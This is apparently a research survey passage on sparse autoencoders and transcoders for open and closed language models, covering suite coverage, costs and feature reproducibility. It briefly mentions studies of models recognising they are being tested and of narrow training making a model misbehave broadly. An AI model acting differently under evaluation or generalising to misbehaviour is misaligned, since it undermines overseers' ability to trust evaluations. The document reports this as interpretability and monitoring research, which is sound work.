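| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | All | SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders; CLTs for 270M and 1B | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | Both |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | All | Residual stream SAEs | 32,768 to 131,072 | Base, except a tuned Qwen3.5-27B |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | SAEs and transcoders | 32,768 or 131,072 | Base |
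| Hanna's transcoders | Qwen3 14B | All | Transcoders | 163,840 | Tuned |
| Anthropic fellows' CLTs | Gemma 2 2B | All | CLTs | About 426,000 or 2.5 million for Gemma 2 2B; 524,000 for Llama 3.2 1B | Base |

Gemma Scope 2 is by far the most complete public set. For every layer of every Gemma 3 model, it includes sparse autoencoders at three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) and transcoders with and without a skip connection. Each comes in two widths and at two levels of sparsity, which makes 20 dictionaries per layer, or 1,240 for the 62 layers of the base Gemma 3 27B. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of each for the instruction-tuned model.

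The widest dictionaries, with a million features, cover only the residual stream at four layers of each model. In Gemma 3 27B, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Dictionaries at other layers have at most 262,144 features, so researchers cannot follow a concept from layer to layer if it has its own feature only in the widest dictionaries.

Gemma Scope 2 provides cross-layer transcoders only for models of up to 1 billion parameters, and the fellows' versions cover models only up to 2.6 billion. Anyone tracing circuits in the larger Gemma 3 models has to use single-layer transcoders, which produce bigger diagrams. Gemma Scope 2 still improves on the first Gemma Scope, in which Lieberum and colleagues covered only three residual stream layers of the 27B model, at a single width of 131,072, and trained transcoders only for the 2B model.

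*Qwen-Scope* contains only residual stream autoencoders, so it shows which features are present after each layer but not how an MLP computes one from another. Hanna's transcoders show how MLPs compute features in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they don't cover Qwen3.5. *Qwen-Scope* also covers only the base or the tuned version of each model, so it cannot show what instruction tuning changed. The largest dense model it covers has 27 billion parameters.

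Qwen-Scope covers two models that are closer in architecture to a flagship than Gemma 3 27B, which Gemma Scope 2 covers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, as is Gemini 2.5, while Gemma 3 27B is dense. The two Qwen models have 30 and 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on each token. For these two, the Qwen Team trained extra dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream, compared with 16 times for the dense Qwen models.

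### Larger and newer open models

Few public dictionaries cover models above 35 billion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published one sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B and one for Llama 3.1 8B in January 2025. The first covers layer 50 with an L0 of 121, and the second covers layer 19 with an L0 of 91, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. When Neuronpedia added the 70B model that November, its *Fall Update* called it "our biggest model yet".

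Goodfire also trained two autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One was trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model this large, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, according to its download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Anyone can use these to see what a feature responds to, but testing it on new text or steering with it still requires running R1. One of the two autoencoder files was wrong when first uploaded, and Goodfire replaced it.

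The R1 work gives a reason to want dictionaries for large models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports two effects that the company had not seen in non-reasoning models. Steering from the first token of R1's reasoning failed, and worked only after the model had written an opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Turning some features up too far also made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, but if they hold up, someone who had learned to steer on a smaller, non-reasoning model would choose the wrong place to intervene in R1.

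Goodfire later trained an autoencoder on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* shows sample features and steering results but includes no download of the dictionary.

For newer models, outsiders have often done the work that Google and Alibaba did for Gemma 3 and Qwen3:

- **gpt-oss-20b**: This is an open model from OpenAI, but Andy Arditi, an independent researcher, trained the dictionaries that Neuronpedia hosts. They cover the residual stream and have 131,072 features each, according to Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B*.
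- **DeepSeek**: Neuronpedia's only DeepSeek dictionaries are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The OpenMOSS team made them.
- **Gemma 4**: David Chanin trained autoencoders for one layer each of the 31B, E4B and E2B models. They are among 14 recent additions that Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, list, each for a single layer near the middle of its model.
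- **Qwen3.8-27B**: An independent suite, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, covers all 64 layers with 40,960 features each, but its training data is almost all code.

Two other projects cover every layer of a Gemma 4 model. *gemma-loupe* has 49,152 features for each of the 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes a set of dictionaries for Gemma 4 31B with 43,008 features at each of 60 layers, about 2.6 million in total. Claude and GPT-4o independently labeled 50 features per layer, for a total of 3,000, or roughly one in 860. Chanin's dictionary for the same model has three times as many features as each of Kruger's, but covers only layer 30.

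None of these Gemma 4 releases includes transcoders. Researchers can use the releases to look for Gemma 3 features in the newer models, but to trace circuits they have to use Gemma 3 or train their own transcoders.

### What a suite costs

A well-funded academic group can train one dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues trained one with 131,072 features on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips, at 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. But the first Gemma Scope contains over 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. If each version took a day, training them all on the same eight chips would take over five years.

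Storage is the other large expense. For a single site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes). The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes). Lieberum and colleagues estimated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them by rerunning the language model. Gemma Scope 2 required about five times as much storage, 110 petabytes. Google DeepMind says that, to its knowledge, the suite is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

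These totals depend more on the number of sites and layers than on the size of the language model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire stored one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression. A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten servers could finish in six hours. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and storing the residual stream at all of them would take about 2 petabytes, less than a tenth of what the first Gemma Scope used. The difference is partly because Goodfire used fewer tokens and compressed its data, but it still suggests that storage isn't what prevents a full residual stream suite for a trillion-parameter open model.

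A very wide dictionary can have more parameters than the language model it is trained on. For a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, a dictionary with 34 million features, as many as Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, would have about 361 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the whole model.

Some independent developers save money by training their dictionaries on much less text. The Qwen3.8 dictionaries were each trained on 110 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion in the first Gemma Scope. They leave only 6% to 23% of the variance unexplained, but their maker built them to help speed up code generation, and a low error on code wouldn't show that the features describe how the model handles a medical question or a threat.

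### Training text and licences

A developer can train dictionaries on text like its model's pretraining data, which outsiders usually cannot obtain. The Qwen Team used in-house pretraining data. McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. Lieberum and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 dictionaries on text from Gemma 1's pretraining distribution.

Researchers outside a model's developer rely on public text to train dictionaries. Hanna's transcoder for layer 10 of Qwen3-4B was trained on a version of the Pile, a large public text collection, according to Neuronpedia's *10-TRANSCODER-HP* entry. Goodfire trained its Llama dictionaries on a million chatbot conversations. A dictionary trained on chats is likely to have fewer features for legal documents than one trained on web pages, whatever the language model knows about law. Two public dictionaries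 can therefore differ because of their training text even if the models they describe are alike.

Most of the licences are permissive. Both Gemma suites use CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse with credit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists an MIT licence for Hanna's Qwen3 transcoders and Apache 2.0 for the Llama Scope transcoders. The paper also uses the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with permission from their author.

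Anyone using a dictionary also has to follow the language model's separate terms. Google's own terms of use apply to Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Meta's community licences apply to Llama. Gemma 4 has simpler terms because Google DeepMind released it under Apache 2.0.

Researchers have often used the fellows' cross-layer transcoders in experiments. For example, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) uses two of them to find features linked to rhyming words. Outsiders can also train their own dictionaries, and software libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) make it easier to train cross-layer transcoders.

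### Dictionaries for closed models

The most detailed account of a dictionary for a closed model is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). It describes three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. All three used the residual stream at the middle layer, where the researchers expected to find abstract features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

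To choose the width and training time, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller dictionaries and measured how the loss fell with more computation. As computation increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The share of features that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens rose with width, from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had about 11.7 million working features out of 34 million.

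The paper shows the texts and images that activate individual features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and links to pages with larger random samples of activations. Other published features relate to deception, bias, flawed code and dangerous content. But Anthropic did not report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer in the publication, citing safety and competition.

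The best-documented features are not typical. Templeton and colleagues chose the four they examined most closely because their meanings were straightforward, and warned that these were not representative. They analyzed a random sample separately. One of the four represents the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept that almost any language model would learn.

OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. It released its code and a website for viewing features, but it released trained dictionaries only for open models. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* hosts one public set for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters.

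OpenAI later used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o to study why narrow training on bad answers can make a model misbehave more broadly. Two outside researchers, Arditi and Chen, tried the same approach on the open models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training dictionaries for seven layers of each.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic moved from sparse autoencoders to a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It published ten investigations, based on attribution graphs, of behaviour such as multi-step reasoning, hallucination and planning a rhyme. Each graph shows the features involved on a chosen prompt. Outsiders can study these examples but cannot produce graphs for new prompts, so they cannot tell how often the same circuit appears.

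Anthropic has also used dictionary features to assess models before release, for example by looking for internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized when it was being tested. System cards, the reports that accompany new models, describe selected features and what happened when researchers changed them, but don't include the dictionary. Anthropic was still working on the method in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* included preliminary research by Anthropic fellows on a variant called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

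The trained interpretability tools that Anthropic has released are for other companies' models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a recent example, models that Anthropic trained to translate the activations of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B directly into English. These models are not dictionaries, and their explanations can be wrong, but their release shows that a company with closed models can contribute to research on open ones without revealing anything about its own.

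Even less is public about Gemini. Neither the Gemma Scope 2 paper nor its announcement mentions a dictionary trained on Gemini. Google might have private ones, but those documents give no width, layer or sample feature that outsiders could compare with Gemma's. McDougall and colleagues say they are more excited about large-scale circuit analysis and practical uses such as debugging than about research into new kinds of sparse autoencoder.

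### How large is the gap?

Developers have disclosed enough to compare widths in three cases.

| Closed model | Features in its dictionary | Widest of the same type in the main public suites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million (SAE) | 1.05 million | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 16 million (SAE) | 1.05 million | About 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million (CLT) | About 2.5 million | About 12 |

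The 32-fold ratio overstates the difference in working features. If nearly all the features in Gemma Scope 2's widest dictionaries fire, Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has about 11 times as many working features as one of them. Adding up the features in a whole suite would understate the difference. The first Gemma Scope has over 30 million features in total, almost as many as the largest Claude dictionary, but they are spread over more than 400 dictionaries, and Lieberum and colleagues note that many of them probably overlap.

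Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be to have a feature for it. A particular toxin or an unusual form of deception might therefore have its own feature in a 34-million-feature dictionary and none in a million-feature one, even if the language models behind the two dictionaries represent it equally well. Safety researchers are likely to care about these rare concepts.

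A larger model probably represents more concepts, so dictionaries of the same width would not be equivalent across models of different sizes. One could instead compare the number of features per activation dimension. The widest dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B have 195 features per residual stream dimension, and those in Qwen-Scope have between 16 and 64. This ratio is unavailable for Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic kept the model's dimensions private.

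The gap in model size is harder to determine because the developers of these closed models have not disclosed their parameter counts. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of open cross-layer transcoders, estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models it tested, which had up to 2.6 billion parameters. Relative to the largest of these, that would be 260 billion to 2.6 trillion parameters. The upper end seems high for a model that Anthropic sold as small and fast.

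Large open models give a rough idea of how big closed flagships might be. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If those closed models were about as large as Kimi K3, they would have roughly 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, 40 times as many as Llama 3.3 70B and four times as many as DeepSeek R1. But similar scores don't imply similar sizes, and total parameter counts overstate the difference when a model uses only some of its parameters on each token.

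Outsiders would also struggle to find an open model and a closed flagship from the same company that both have published features. Google has published extensive suites of dictionaries for Gemma but no corresponding features from Gemini. Anthropic has published features from Claude, but the open models available for comparison come from other companies. OpenAI comes closest, since researchers could compare Arditi's gpt-oss-20b features with the GPT-4o features that OpenAI has described. They would have to match the features using the published descriptions and example texts, because they couldn't run GPT-4o's dictionary on new text.

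## Would a second dictionary of the same model find the same features?

Training a dictionary involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the dictionary's initial weights. If changing the seed changes some of the features, dictionaries of two models will differ somewhat even if the models are identical. Researchers therefore need to know how well two dictionaries of the same model agree before they can interpret agreement between dictionaries of different models.

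Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers train a 1,000-feature dictionary on an open model and another on a flagship, and 300 features match. That count alone can make the models look less similar than they are, because two dictionaries of the same model also differ. Suppose the researchers train a second dictionary on the open model with a new seed, and only 420 of its features match the first. A perfect copy of the open model would also have about 420 matches, so the flagship has 71% as many matches as a copy would. If two dictionaries of the flagship share only 300 features, the open model's dictionary matches the flagship's as well as another dictionary of the flagship would.

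The second dictionary also shows which failed matches are better evidence that the flagship lacks a concept. Suppose 290 of the 300 matches involve the 420 features that appeared again when the seed changed. Then 69% of those 420 features have a counterpart in the flagship, compared with 10 of the other 580, or 2%. If one of those 580 has no counterpart, that is little evidence that the flagship lacks the concept, because the second dictionary of the open model lacked the feature too.

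### Changing only the seed

Researchers can directly compare the feature directions in two dictionaries of the same model, because both dictionaries describe the same activations. They usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each dictionary and changed only the random seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

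Only 42% of features passed the similarity cutoff. For a dictionary with 131,072 features on an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, 30% passed. The choice of cutoff probably matters little, since most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated. Adding more seeds raised the share of matched features slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

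Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only that label could predict with about 87% accuracy which texts activated it. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on short strings inside longer words. A researcher who had only the second dictionary might never have learned that Pythia distinguishes these country names.

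In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. For each feature of one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were "stable", with a match in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were "unstable", with a match in at most 5%.

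The 75% and 42% figures are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, in dictionaries half as wide, at a different site in a different model. When setups differ this much, no single published figure can serve as the benchmark for all comparisons.

Stable features matter more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features because those fire less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

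The unstable features still reflect something real in the model. Together, their directions occupy a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones do, and this region is much the same from seed to seed. Similarly, two surveyors could each map the whole of the same field, even if one used axes running north and east and the other used diagonal axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Comparing two models only feature by feature could therefore miss real agreement in the regions that groups of features span.

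Longer training reduces the problem without removing it. In the main GPT-2 setup, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of dictionary matters more, as these results from the same GPT-2 layer show:

| Type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
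| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Other things being equal, the JumpReLU dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 should thus be somewhat more reproducible than the TopK dictionaries in Qwen-Scope. But dictionaries usually differ in other ways too, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries get wider or allow more active features.

### Changing the training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and kept the other settings fixed. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares of features that matched the reference for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

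| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Dictionaries trained on only 5 million tokens were modestly worse at reconstruction than the reference, and those trained on 25 or 50 million were generally very close to it. A dictionary can therefore preserve the information the model uses for its predictions even when few of the dictionary's features are reproducible. This is a reason for caution about dictionaries trained on little text, such as the Qwen3.8 suite, which used 110 million tokens per dictionary.

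The match rates are hard to interpret on their own. A second 500-million-token dictionary with a new seed would not match the reference perfectly either, so 29% may be closer to the highest achievable rate than it looks. But the dictionaries may have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). That would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. If the seed was the same throughout, the match rates for independent runs would probably be lower.

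### Standard scores miss the problem

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined in two ways whether good scores on standard tests show that a single dictionary's features are real.

The first experiment used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each dictionary also had 3,200 features and a target L0 (average number of active features) of 20. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four dictionary types explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

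Second, they trained dictionaries on real activations while preventing part of each from learning. One version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values. Another kept its encoder random, and a third let the directions move only slightly, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they began. If the standard tests measured whether a dictionary had learned the model's features, these versions should have done badly. Instead they nearly matched normal dictionaries:

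| Test | Restricted dictionaries | Fully trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept in a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with fixed random directions would fail a retraining test, because a new seed would give it different directions. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, and two independent sets of random directions of this size would have almost no pairs with a similarity of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a related check by training dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated interpretability scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

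Reproducibility is a better filter than those scores, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that recurrence across runs does not by itself validate a feature's meaning. Ten dictionaries could all contain a feature labeled "deception" that actually responds to courtroom vocabulary.

### The same concept can have a different causal role

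Even when two dictionaries contain a feature for the same thing, removing it may have different effects in each. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* using features that respond to one word and its variants. These are the easiest features to match across dictionaries because the word identifies them.

Cho and colleagues removed such features from all or nearly all layers of each model, in seven combinations of model and dictionary. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing a feature lowered the model's score for that feature's word significantly more than removing a comparable control feature did. So these features usually have a causal role. Removing them from early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing them from late layers mostly changed the output directly.

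The size of the role depended on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues measured "recovery", the share of features whose word kept roughly the same rank among the model's candidate words after the removal. High recovery suggests that other features carry the same information. Recovery was 96% to 98% for Llama Scope, but 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models.

Cho and colleagues attribute this contrast to the dictionaries, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the language models could also be responsible. The comparisons within a single model are more convincing. On Gemma 3 1B, recovery was 91% with Gemma Scope features and 68% with features from a BatchTopK dictionary. Removal had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope and 18 of 25 with the BatchTopK dictionary.

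The activation function does not seem to explain the difference. Across 627 matched words in two Gemma models, removing BatchTopK features did more damage than removing Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. But when Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries that differed only in activation function, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing TopK features. The training text, the width or other parts of the training recipe could still be causes. Anyone who finds that a feature matters in an open model but not in a flagship would have to rule out these causes before concluding that the models differ.

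### Is there one correct list of features?

Better or larger dictionaries might resolve these disagreements by converging on the features the model actually uses. Researchers call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that do not break down further.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical list of features. They moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching, and showed that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained a "meta-SAE", a dictionary trained on another dictionary's directions. Features from a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so the larger dictionary's features were not basic units either. They suggest choosing a dictionary's width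 to suit the task. An early version of the seed study, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), goes further and concludes that dictionaries "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that a model builds each representation $f(x)$ from a fixed set of $M$ atomic features, of which at most $K$ are active on any input:

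$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of an atom and $z_i(x)$ is its strength. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the inputs combine atoms in enough different ways, no other dictionary is as efficient. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must allow at least twice as many active features. For example, someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent one word for the pair, but would then need two words to describe a tree on its own, the new one and another meaning "without the sidewalk". Using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" takes no more vocabulary and is more useful.

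Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, so the most important result for comparing them is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of width $m$ then recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

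where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the width.

A wider dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. For example, suppose there are six atoms, active on 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1% of inputs, and $C$ is 2. With three features, the tail is 5% + 2% + 1% = 8%, so the theorem guarantees the atoms active on at least 2 × 8% = 16% of inputs, the first two. With five features, the tail is 1% and the threshold is 2%, so it guarantees the first five.

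The theorem guarantees surprisingly little for realistic widths. If the frequency of atoms falls as a power law with exponent 1.5, the guaranteed number grows only with the cube root of the width. Dictionaries recovered far more in Peng and colleagues' simulations, so the case for the theory depends mostly on testing its predictions. There are three:

1. *Across widths*: many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
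2. *Across data*: dictionaries trained on different text should share the features that are common in both.
3. *Across levels of detail*: a large enough dictionary should contain both a general feature and its more specific versions, so a general feature that splits should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries for two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts and dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary for the Google model had a match in all five larger dictionaries, compared with 69% for the open model. When the training text differed, 26% to 59% of directions matched. The median match rate was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data.

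A feature for texts that begin with "a" illustrates the third prediction. In the 512-feature dictionary, it fired on 96% of texts beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". At width 2,048, separate features for "ab" and "ap" had appeared, and the general feature fired on only 24% and 34%. At width 131,072, the specific features remained, but a general feature again fired on 95% and 93%. This drop in the general feature's firing rate disappeared when the narrower dictionaries could use as many active features as the widest, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused most of the splitting.

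### Can both views be right?

Agreement falls with width, but this is less of a problem for the recovery principle than it seems, because the shared percentage can fall while the number of shared features rises. Two wide dictionaries may share all the common features and differ in a long tail of rare ones. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, dictionaries shared 42% of 32,768 features (about 13,800) on one language model and 30% of 131,072 (about 39,300) on another. Because the models differ, these figures only illustrate the point. But Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all found that common features are generally easier to recover or reproduce than rare ones.

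The views conflict more directly over which features are basic. Leask and colleagues broke features of a large dictionary into features of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, expressing a feature from the 4,096-feature dictionary as a mixture of separate features from the widest dictionary. The original feature fired on the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Since researchers can decompose features in both directions, decomposition alone does not show which ones are basic.

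Peng and colleagues propose that dictionaries of intermediate width, or with too few active features, learn "molecules" that mix a general feature with a specific one. These mixtures share a component, so their directions should be similar, and the similarity should decrease once the dictionary is large enough. Among features for texts that begin with "a" plus a second letter, the median similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at width 131,072. This supports the theory, though only for one small family of features.

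The more serious limitation is that both tested models are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector that represents its meaning. Most published dictionaries instead describe activations for single tokens inside a model that writes text. Token activations carry more information about word fragments, capitalisation and punctuation, the kinds of pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues found to be least stable. Persistence could therefore be lower in those dictionaries. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

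The recovery principle also applies only if training comes reasonably close to the best possible dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial data with known atoms. The dictionaries were wide enough to hold all the atoms, yet most types of dictionary found fewer than one in ten. A canonical list would be of limited use if ordinary training seldom found it.

### Comparing a narrow public dictionary with a wide private one

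Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the widest ones in Gemma Scope 2, and Peng and colleagues tested the same ratio, from 4,096 to 131,072. If the atomic theory holds inside language models, most common features in a narrow public dictionary should also appear in a wide private one, provided both models represent the same concepts. A common public feature with no private counterpart would then be evidence of a real difference between the models.

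A private feature with no public counterpart would be much weaker evidence, since it may just be rare. The 70% persistence rate probably doesn't apply to a million-feature dictionary, which contains many more rare features than one with 4,096, because rare features are less likely to persist.

If there is no canonical list of features, even the first inference is doubtful. The wide dictionary might split one public feature into several private ones, or divide the same region of activation space along different directions. Researchers would then do better to test whether some *combination* of private features predicts where the public feature fires. A positive result would be weaker evidence of transfer than finding the same feature in both models, but it may be enough for monitoring.

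A wide dictionary may also have the wrong sparsity. Peng and colleagues predict that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strict. This would explain why features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco locations lie close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. These features would be "molecules", or combinations of simpler features, that share a San Francisco component. If so, the private dictionary may lack some general features that exist in both the narrow public one and the flagship.

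### What the extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 allow

Every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Matches between its layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed, and the suite cannot be used to benchmark how much features depend on the seed.

Gemma Scope 2 can be used to test this. McDougall and colleagues trained additional seeds of the sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders at four depths in each Gemma 3 model. They also trained additional seeds of the cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. The extra seeds cover only one combination of width and L0 for each type, and the published evaluations do not compare them. But anyone can download them and measure how closely dictionaries of the same model agree, for all five models. Before claiming that a Gemma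 feature exists in another model, a researcher can check whether it reappears in a second dictionary of the same Gemma model.

Using different seeds also helps in comparing base and instruction-tuned models, whose dictionaries share a starting point. To avoid that shared start, a researcher can compare the base dictionary from one seed with the tuned dictionary from another. If they agree about as well as two base dictionaries with different seeds, instruction tuning probably changed few of the features that the dictionaries capture reliably.

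Researchers could use the suite's range of widths to run a version of the test that Peng and colleagues left open. The suite has residual stream dictionaries with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features at the same four depths, so researchers can count how many of the narrowest dictionary's features also appear in all the wider ones. A high count would only partly support the atomic theory, because Matryoshka training is designed to preserve general features as dictionaries widen. A low count would be harder to reconcile with the theory, unless the sparsity settings caused it. Researchers can check this because each width comes at L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150.

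## Can features be matched between a small model and a larger one?

Retraining a dictionary on the same model changes many of its features, so a comparison between two models has to allow for that variation. Researchers have tried pairing the features of separately trained dictionaries, translating a small model's dictionary into a larger model's activations, and training one dictionary on several models at once. They have found overlap with all three methods, in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

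### Pairing features by when they fire

Two models' feature directions lie in unrelated coordinates, but researchers can compare the tokens on which the features fire. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with pairs of models that share a tokenizer. For Gemma, they ran 22,500 tokens of web text through both models and then took these steps:

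1. For each feature in one dictionary, compute the correlation between its strengths and those of every feature in the other dictionary.
2. Pair it with the feature that has the highest correlation.
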